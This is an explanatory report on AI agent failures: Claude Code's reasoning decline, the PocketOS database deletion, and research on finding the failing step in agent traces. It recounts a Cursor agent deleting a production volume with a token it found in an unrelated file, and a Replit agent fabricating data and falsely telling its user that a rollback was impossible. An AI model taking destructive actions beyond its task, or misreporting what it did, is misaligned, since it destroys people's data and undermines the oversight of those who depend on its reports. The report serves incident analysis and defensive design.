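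The analysis also reports that a script caught Claude trying to stop early or disclaim responsibility for a failure 173 times from 8 March and never before. Vanik wrote the script in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't running yet. The total also doesn't match its breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day. Searching the February transcripts for the script's finished list of phrases would have given a fair comparison.

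### What only Anthropic could check

The analysis attributed the decline mainly to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. The share of reasoning blocks hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% by 12 March. It passed half on 8 March, the day of the first independent report of a decline. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the change affected only the display of reasoning, and that hidden reasoning could look like missing reasoning in an analysis of local transcripts.

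The analysis had already partly addressed this. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, which is a string of characters. In the 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the signature's length had a 0.971 correlation with the length of the reasoning. From the signatures alone, the analysis estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. If so, the reasoning became shorter before Claude Code began to hide it, so the hiding cannot have started the decline. This supports Cherny on that point and weakens the analysis's own headline claim.

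Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain the drop in February. One was the medium effort default, but he dated it to 3 March, too late to have affected February. The other was "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason instead of giving it a fixed budget. It became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which fits the logs well. But the new default came with a new model, and Vanik's logs cannot separate their effects. Users can switch adaptive thinking off, so replaying the same tasks on Opus 4.6 with and without it would show how much of the change was due to the setting.

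Some hours later, Cherny came closer to finding the cause after reading five transcripts that users had submitted. Telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to the company, showed that every request in these sessions was sent with effort set to high, so the medium default could not explain the failures. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and its answers were correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suggested that users turn adaptive thinking off while his team investigated.

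Five transcripts from dissatisfied users can suggest a cause but cannot show how often it causes failures. Users who tried the remedy got inconclusive results. One reported a huge improvement, but another submitted several new sessions in which Claude still made mistakes with adaptive thinking off. Only Anthropic could have compared error rates across all sessions with and without reasoning, because its telemetry recorded reasoning and effort for every request. Vanik's analysis included a request for part of that information, a count of reasoning tokens with each response, so that customers could check for themselves.

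Several commenters were angry that the original complaint on GitHub stayed closed while Cherny acknowledged a possible fault in a forum thread. Another commenter pointed out that the two replies were five hours apart and new data had arrived in between. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to answer its specific questions on the record. After the postmortem, Fortune (2026) described users who had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier response. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes, and it gives no figures for the length of Claude's reasoning before and after 9 February. The fall in Vanik's logs that month still has no confirmed explanation.

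## The deleted PocketOS database and failures of data access

A failure of data access can do its damage in a single step, unlike Anthropic's bugs, which made Claude somewhat worse for many people over several weeks. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking.

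Most of the evidence comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its account on 28 April in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither post includes a full trace of the session. Cursor could have supplied one, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

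### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was doing what Crane calls a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with a login or key, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.

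The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the command to delete a volume, and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and carried out the command. Crane said this took nine seconds. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, he told Aquino (2026) that he was watching on his computer and then texts began to arrive because systems were going down.

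| Link in the chain | What the accounts establish | Log that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A routine staging task; Crane says he never asked for a deletion | The user's messages and the system prompt in Cursor's trace |
| Decision | The agent chose to delete a volume | The model's output just before the call, and the call itself |
| Credential | A token from an unrelated file | The entry for reading that file, matched to the token in Railway's log |
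| Permission | Access to everything in the account | Railway's record of the token's scope on 24 April |
| Confirmation | Railway asked for none; nobody has published Cursor's settings | Cursor's approval events and settings; Railway's request log |
| Target | A volume with production (live) data | Railway's record of which environments used that identifier |
| Recovery | Railway restored the data two or three days later | The backup inventory, the restore log and the support messages |

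Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete production data, but disagree on whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens have no separate permissions and that each is "effectively root", meaning unrestricted. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: the whole account, one workspace, one project (which a customer can narrow to one environment), and a login system for outside apps in which the user grants each permission individually. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

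Railway's answer addresses only part of the complaint. The first three levels limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab describes no way to restrict such a token to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. If the domains belonged to live services, PocketOS would have needed a token for the production environment, which could presumably have deleted the production volume too. A token limited by operation, as Crane demanded, would have let PocketOS change the domains without also being able to delete the volume.

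Either Cursor or Railway could have required confirmation before the deletion. In *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a different user's deleted files, replies apparently from Cursor's staff explain that commands need a person's confirmation by default, but that an agent runs them without it if the user has switched on Auto-Run or put the command on an approved list. Cursor's protection for files outside the project covers its editing tools but not terminal commands, and the PocketOS deletion was a terminal command. Crane does not say which settings he used. If Auto-Run was on, the missing check was a configuration choice. If it was off and no prompt appeared, Cursor had a defect. If a prompt appeared and somebody accepted it, human review failed.

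The records are clearer on Railway's side. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. This was documented behaviour. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website.

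The least certain part of the failure is how the command came to target the production volume. Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, but the request contained an identifier, and the agent later wrote that it had not checked whether the environments shared that identifier. If only the names matched, the agent may have picked the wrong one of two volumes, and clearer names might have prevented the mistake. If both environments used one identifier, deleting the "staging" volume would have deleted the production data however carefully the agent chose, and Railway would have to change how the command works.

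### The decision and the permission

The agent made a poor decision. Deleting storage is a drastic response to a credential problem, and the agent could have asked Crane first. But the command was destructive because the token worked outside staging. With a staging-only token, the same command would probably have produced an error message or destroyed some test data. Even if the agent had stopped to ask, the token would have stayed in its file, where the next agent or an intruder could have found it.

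Investigators need two logs to prove the two faults. Railway's log can prove what the token permitted, but not who chose to use it, since Crane would have left the same entry by typing the command himself. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request as it would one from a person's command line or an automated script. Cursor's trace can prove that the model chose to use the token, because it contains the model's output before the call. The trace shows that the deletion succeeded, but not what else the token could have done.

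Engineers could estimate how often the model makes this choice by replaying the task in an isolated copy of the system, with the same files and token and a fake Railway API that records deletions without performing them. If the model deletes nothing in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. A company that runs thousands of such tasks a year can't rely on that result to protect its database. A better model would make errors less likely, and narrowing the token's permissions would limit the loss from any that still occur, including those no test anticipated.

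The same reasoning favours a confirmation step. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing the database costs $200,000, a confirmation costs $2 of somebody's time, and the person catches half of all mistaken deletions. By the formula for worthwhile reviews, the confirmation pays for itself if more than one deletion in 50,000 is a mistake. Companies rarely delete production volumes, so these prompts would add little to the approval fatigue of confirming routine commands all day.

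Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token and an old API endpoint that lacked the delay. Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. He argued that instructions in a system prompt are only advisory, so the API and the token system have to enforce the limits. The incident supports his argument, because nothing outside the model blocked the deletion. PocketOS had also left a powerful token where an agent could read it, although Crane says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do.

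### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a confession and treated it as the agent's testimony "on the record, in writing", and many news outlets described it the same way in their headlines.

The agent's explanation of the deletion is weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes such an explanation as new text, based on the conversation so far and the question it was asked. The model can describe the rules and the command correctly because both are in the conversation, but an investigator can read them in the trace without its help. The trace can confirm claims about what the model assumed before the deletion only if it contains reasoning from that time. The question also affects the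 explanation, since an angry user who asks for a reason invites an apology. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* pointed out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots.

The rule against destructive commands that the agent quotes in its reply covers only git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), Farrant described the rule as a safeguard against destructive commands in general, which is broader than the wording the agent quoted. Crane says the project had its own explicit safety rules, and one of them may have covered the deletion. The exact prompt sent to the model would settle this. If it mentioned only git, the agent admitted to breaking a rule it had not been given, and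 the incident also involved an incomplete prompt.

Investigators can still draw hypotheses from the agent's explanation. For example, they can test the claim about staging by replaying the task many times with the volume clearly labelled as production data and comparing the results with runs that use the original label. If the agent deletes the volume far less often with the new label, confusion between environments probably contributed. If the rate stays the same, the agent's stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete.

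An earlier case shows how inaccurate an agent's account can be. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, despite instructions not to change anything. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent also fabricated data to cover up the error. Vanlightly recounts that it told Lemkin a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The OECD's entry, which is at least partly AI-generated, still describes the loss as permanent. A log of the agent's calls would show whether it had looked for a saved copy before saying that none could be restored.

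### Backups that seemed to be gone

PocketOS's recovery also went wrong because of a mistaken belief about the data. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

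Newer copies did exist. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The old API command had also deleted linked records, which made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane reasonably concluded from what he could see that no newer copies existed.

Cooper told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Farrant dates it to Monday. Either way, most of the delay came before the restoration began, for reasons that aren't clear from the accounts. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him, but later in the same post he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. The timestamped support messages would show when someone at Railway first looked for the off-site copy.

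Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. These changes would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, provided somebody noticed in time. The company also recommends a newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects the agent can access, and provides a fixed set of tools. The fixed set rules out some actions, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to it, so Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

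### Stale, missing and forbidden data

An AI system that reads data to answer a question can be misled in the same way Crane was. These failures may go unnoticed for longer because nothing is deleted and the answer often looks normal.

The clothing shop's expired refund policy was stale data, which the date of the retrieved document would reveal. Missing data is harder to diagnose because several events can produce the same answer. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that there is no special policy for damaged coats. The assistant may have searched and found nothing, the document store may have refused it access, or the assistant may never have searched. The first problem is fixed by writing or indexing the policy, the second by granting access, and the third by changing the prompt or the software so that the assistant searches first. If the log records a refusal as an empty list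 of results, an engineer may waste days on the search function when the account only lacked a permission.

A correct answer is still a failure if it relies on data the user is not allowed to see. In another invented case, the shop gives its employees an assistant that reads files through a single service account, which can open the payroll folder. An employee asks what a typical supervisor earns, and the assistant answers accurately from other people's pay slips. An accuracy test would not flag this. The log has to record both the employee who asked and the account that opened the file, so that an auditor can look for documents the employee had no right to read. Rerunning the question with the employee's own permissions should remove the pay slips from the results. If they still appear, the payroll folder is open to too many people.

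### What an access log must hold

Reads and deletions call for the same five fields, together with a time and a trace identifier.

| Field | What the log must record | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent or program that acted, and the person it was working for | Cursor's agent, working for Crane |
| Credential | Which token or account it used, and where it obtained it | The token for custom domains, from an unrelated file |
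| Scope | What the credential permitted at that moment | Everything in the account |
| Resource | The exact object and its environment; for a document, also its version and confidentiality label | The volume with production data |
| Result | Success, refusal or no match, and what changed | Immediate deletion; backups no longer visible |

Logs need separate fields for the actor's identity and the credential used, because an agent often uses a person's token. Before the incident, Abdelwahab had published a simplified version of Railway's code for delayed deletions, which makes each deletion searchable by volume and user. A user's name would not distinguish Crane from his agent. Giving each agent its own token solves this and lets the company cancel the agent's access without locking out the person. The log should identify the token by a label or fingerprint, because including the token itself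 would create another file where an agent might find it.

The log has to record the token's scope at the time of the call. By the time an investigator inspects the token a week later, somebody might have narrowed its scope, and Railway changed what the delete command does within days of the deletion. The log also needs to be stored where the agent can't access it, since a token that can delete a database may also be able to delete the records of the deletion.

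In the PocketOS case, the earliest warning would have been the log entry recording that the agent opened the file containing the token, which it had no reason to use for its task. Alerting a person at that point would probably have been too late to stop the deletion, which took nine seconds. An automatic rule could have blocked the token's use from a staging session, and a 48-hour undo period would have left time to recover the data even after a late alert.

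## Experiments on finding the failing step in an agent's trace

A single command deleted PocketOS's database and the effects appeared within seconds, so nobody had to search for the failing step. Many other failures do require a search. Anthropic's engineers, for example, took weeks to trace complaints about Claude to their causes. A company whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day can't do that for every failure, so researchers have tested whether a language model can read the trace of a failed task and identify the step that went wrong, which they call failure attribution.

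### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the failing step by asking what would have happened without it. Let *τ* be the trace of a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) equal 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take one mistaken action, by agent *i* at step *t*. Keep everything before it, replace it with a correct action, let the later steps adjust, and call the new trace *τ*′. The mistake is a decisive error if

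*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0,

which means that correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest is the failing step, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step that human annotators labelled. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because a run may have dozens of steps but only a handful of agents. A method can also pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

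In an invented example, the clothing shop asks a team of agents to refund everyone who bought a coat from a recalled batch and then claim the money back from the manufacturer.

| Step | Agent | Logged action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides the work among the other agents |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the recall notice, which covers batches 41 to 44 except 43 |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports "recalled batches: 41, 42, 43, 44" |
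| 4 | Orders agent | Finds 60 orders from these four batches |
| 5 | Orders agent | Removes 8 orders that the shop has already refunded |
| 6 | Planner | Draws up a list of 52 refunds |
| 7 | Checker | Compares the list with the researcher's report and approves it |
| 8 | Payments agent | Pays 52 refunds, and every call returns "success" |
| 9 | Claims agent | Submits the claim, which the manufacturer's system rejects because it includes batch 43 |

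The only error message appears at step 9, where the claims agent merely passed on the list it had received. If the researcher had reported the right three batches at step 3, the later steps would have produced a valid claim, so step 3 is the failing step and the researcher is the responsible agent. A method that named step 2 would identify the right agent but the wrong step.

Other researchers would label the same trace differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assign the failure to the step where a later agent misses an error it was supposed to catch. That is step 7 if the checker was supposed to consult the recall notice. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the first change to the stored data after which the right outcome can no longer be reached. That is step 8, when the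 refunds for batch 43 went out. Each label suggests a useful repair, such as a checker that opens the notice or a delay before payment, but a benchmark with one label per run counts only one as correct.

### Three ways of reading a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also published a benchmark, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The tasks are questions from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, and require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for that one question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failing steps.

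The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find those steps in three ways:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Repeated halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and continues until one step is left.

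Halving could easily go wrong on the recall trace. A model that noticed the rejected claim might choose the later half at the first question, and it could then never return to step 3. Reading step by step helps by showing the notice and the mistaken report next to each other, but the model has to decide before it sees how the run ends.

The table gives the results in per cent for the condition closest to a deployed system, in which the model did not have the correct answer to the original question.

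| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at identifying the failing step. Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent but the worst for finding the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute the poor result on steps to the difficulty of retrieving one detail from a long text. The methods did better on easier questions. On the long runs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, and all three methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often across the whole set. That could be enough for a developer to decide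 which agent to improve first.

These scores are out of date, and they were low partly because of the prompts. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added step numbers to the log and a short reminder of the annotators' guidance, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24% when it was given the correct answer. Newer models also do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a step accuracy of 52% on short runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and 39% on long ones with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%. The percentages imply a test set of 28 long runs, so the two Claude models' step accuracies differ by a single run.

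### Checking each step against constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) spells out what each step in a log should have looked like before a judge reads it, so the judge doesn't have to work this out alone. The system converts the log into a standard format and has a language model write constraints, which are conditions that a correct run would meet. Some constraints come from the tool descriptions and the organisation's policy, and others from the run so far. Each has a guard that determines when it applies and an assertion that code or a language model can check. For example, after an agent looked up a product and told the customer there were 11 T-shirt options, the check for one constraint counted the options in the tool's result and found a different number.

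AgentRx records every constraint violation with its evidence, and a judge model uses this record to choose the first failure that the agent did not recover from. On the recall trace, the system might generate the constraint that every reported batch must appear in the notice. Step 3 would violate it, and the record would include the sentence that exempts batch 43.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs. They report a 75% average improvement in step accuracy over an adapted Who&When method, but comparing AgentRx with the same judge model without the added evidence better isolates its contribution.

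| Failed runs | Median steps | Step accuracy, judge alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated retail service (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Sample from two earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gains are large on two sets and small on the other two. On Flash, the best setting used only a checklist of failure types and none of the violations. Choosing the best of several settings for each set also makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced an earlier version tested on 115 runs, reported a gain of 23.6 percentage points over simpler prompts.

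Genuine violations can also lead the judge to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a content-safety block at step 51, which did occur but was a late consequence of the earlier error. The cheaper of AgentRx's two modes costs 18 cents per trace, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone. A person needs over 20 minutes per trace, so a suggested step may well save time even if the engineer often has to look elsewhere.

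### Learning from failed runs

Other researchers train a model on past failures. AgenTracer, described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), is a small open model trained on 2,500 failed runs in which the failing step is labelled. *FALAT* (2026) tests a method that follows the dependencies between steps. It reports step accuracies of 46.0% on the short Who&When runs and 29.1% on the long ones, and says AgenTracer scored 8.7 and 5.2 points lower.

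Step labels are expensive, and most companies know only that a task failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that learns from failed runs without step labels. A small open model converts each step into a list of numbers. Because most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, the method can use these numbers to find what ordinary steps have in common. It then gives a high error score to steps that fit this pattern poorly.

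But later steps often look worse than the original mistake, because they contain the retries and error messages it caused. The method corrects for this by adding to each step's score a fraction of the average score of the later steps that depend on it. It estimates dependence from the model's attention, which is how strongly the model draws on one part of a text when it processes another. In the recall trace, the method would add some of the score of the rejected claim at step 9 to the scores of the earlier refund list and batch report.

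With the open model Qwen3.5-9B, this method found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. The best prompting method with the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. The new method still needed some labelled runs to choose its settings. On another set of Magentic-One runs, it found the labelled step in only 23.2%.

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 named the right step in at most 14.3% of short runs when prompted, but a probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, the model's own accuracy rose to 30.2%. This suggests that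 some of the information is present in the model but does not reach the answer. The probe had an advantage, though, because it learned from labelled runs, including any habits in where annotators place their labels. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that, without further training, activations separate failing steps from others only to a limited extent.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach an answer.

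### Changing a step and running the task again

All the methods so far infer the cause from the log. *DeFA* (2026) comes closer to the formal definition because its judge model assesses whether a correct action at the suspected step would have led to success. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings wrongly at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. DeFA names step 16, which matches the label. But the judge only predicts how the corrected run would end, and nobody executes that run.

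Ma and colleagues do execute it, using a system called DoVer. DoVer first divides a log into attempts, since an agent often makes a new plan when the old one fails. For each attempt, a model guesses the failing step and edits either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the state before that point and lets the agents continue. On the recall trace, it could add "check the notice for exceptions" to the researcher's instructions and continue from step 3. If the claim then succeeds, the result supports the diagnosis. Another failure counts against the diagnosis only if the researcher followed the new instruction.

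DoVer turned 18% of failed AssistantBench runs and 28% of failed GAIA runs into successes. In a different agent framework, it did the same for 49% of failed runs on mathematics problems. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the guesses, depending on task difficulty.

However, a rerun can succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one leads to success. If an agent would succeed on 10% of reruns anyway, five useless replacements have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. Rerunning the original action the same number of times would show whether the agent can succeed without a replacement.

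*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes that comparison. The researchers gave 62 failed runs to 13 models, and each model had to name the failing step and propose one replacement action. The researchers then restored the exact state before that step, carried out an action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's own action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the agent's own action.

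In one run, an agent calculated a customer's compensation but then failed to send the required email correctly. Seven models proposed a corrected email at step 43. With that correction, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email, so the repair scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every time. With its original refund, the agent had succeeded in three of five continuations from that step, probably because restarting there gave it a fresh chance to write the email. The proposed refund therefore scored −60.

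Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, at 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1. None of the differences between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and when Canale and Soulis ran the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, its score rose by 15.2 points. Continuing from a randomly chosen step without any repair succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a diagnosis could get credit for a success that was due to luck.

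| Approach | Source | Does it rerun the failed task? |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the log | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | No |
| A model reads the log and a list of violated constraints | Barke and colleagues | No |
| A model imagines the effect of a correction | *DeFA* | No |
| A method learns error scores from failed runs | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | No |
| A model edits a plan or an instruction | Ma and colleagues | Yes |
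| A model tries several replacements for a step | *CausalFlow* | Yes, and one success is enough |
| A model proposes one replacement action | Canale and Soulis | Yes, and also with the original action |

Only the last three approaches test whether a step caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard under which any claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure must be supported by reruns with that element removed or changed, or by a method that such reruns have validated. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers, so investigators may have to compare success rates over repeated runs instead.

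### Fuller and longer traces

Better logs also make the failing step easier to find. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the failing step from such a log. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems with the full inputs, tool results and configuration. With the full logs, their best log-reading method reached a step accuracy of 30%, compared with 17% without the inputs and configuration. Removing only the inputs lowered it to 19%, so the inputs matter most. Agent accuracy changed less, from 66% to 54%. In this experiment, letting the method rerun parts of the task helped far less than recording what each agent received, raising step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

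The failing step in a long run is hard to find even with complete logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In the median run, 48 steps followed the failing one. In one travel-planning run, an agent mistook nightly hotel prices for the price of a two-night stay, and a later check corrected a different sum in the budget but not the hotel total. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always naming the most common role in each set of tasks would have been right in 40.3% of runs. On a smaller sample, stronger models brought step accuracy to about 30%.

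Models miss causes partly because they stop searching too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Repeatedly prompting the model to look for evidence it had not yet examined raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false causes, from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply letting it continue raised the score only to 0.479.

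Errors tend to occur early in a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that the median error occurred 18% of the way through, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run. They describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

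In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures suggest that separately checking the agent's assumptions against its own log could catch many failures while the task is still running. However, the researchers used Claude to annotate the traces, so the figures depend on its reading, and it had high confidence in only 38 of its records.

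### Disputed labels and several sufficient causes

Most of the scores above measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about the failing step. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators of the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of pairs. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may be defensible.

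A method can also score well without diagnosing anything. Naagarajan and Streif found that in some sets of customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent had given up while the goal was still within reach, and the label marks the point where it stopped. They also searched 596 failures for a step that had put the goal out of reach, and replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of them. On confirmed cases, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

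Benchmarks with artificial errors avoid disputes about where the error is, but their logs can contain clues that reveal its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When built by inserting errors into runs. In one subset, the agent's reasoning disappeared from the log after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

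Many runs may not have a single failing step. In the email example, looking up a particular order at step 34 also repaired the run in three of five attempts. An engineer can accept either repair, but only one would match the label. When *VERSE* (2026) inserted two faults into successful runs, 81% of the runs failed, more than with either fault alone. As in the refund example, correcting one error may not repair a run that contains another, which may be one reason why every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs in *ReplayRCA*.

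Agreement with a label is also a poor guide to usefulness. Canale and Soulis compared the step each model chose with the step most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often, in 87% of runs, but ranked only eighth at repairing the runs.

### Business workflows and the missing reviewer

Most of these benchmarks consist of web questions, coding tasks or simulated customer service. The Flash runs come from real cloud operations, but half of them have three steps or fewer. *ReplayRCA* uses a simulated back office with refunds, recalls and damaged stock, which resembles a company's work more closely. It can restore any earlier state exactly because the whole environment is a program. To do the same, a company would need an isolated copy of its own systems.

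Failures outside the agents are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that a provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these cases, the labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may have made an earlier mistake, but improving only that agent would not prevent the crash.

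This research almost entirely omits one of the four sources of failure, human review. AgentRx's nine categories cover departures from the plan, invented information, invalid tool calls, misread results, misunderstood requests, missing information, unsupported requests, guardrail blocks and system failures. None covers a person approving a bad output or a credential that permits too much. An investigator using the list for PocketOS would probably have to attribute the failure to the agent's decision and leave out the token. Wang and colleagues' framework includes approvals and other human controls, but none of the 95 errors began there, presumably because these systems ran without a person approving their work.

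Chen and colleagues' rule for a missed check could extend to people. If the checker at step 7 of the recall trace were an employee, the rule would place the failure at the approval, provided that checking the notice was part of the employee's job. None of these benchmarks records the details of a review that an investigator would need to explain why the reviewer missed the problem.

Canale and Soulis tested models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action once, without knowing whether the run would fail. Each of the five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they rarely overlooked trouble, but many interventions did not prevent failure. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed these runs afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised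 them live. As a supervisor, it often intervened early and made the agent read a document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake.

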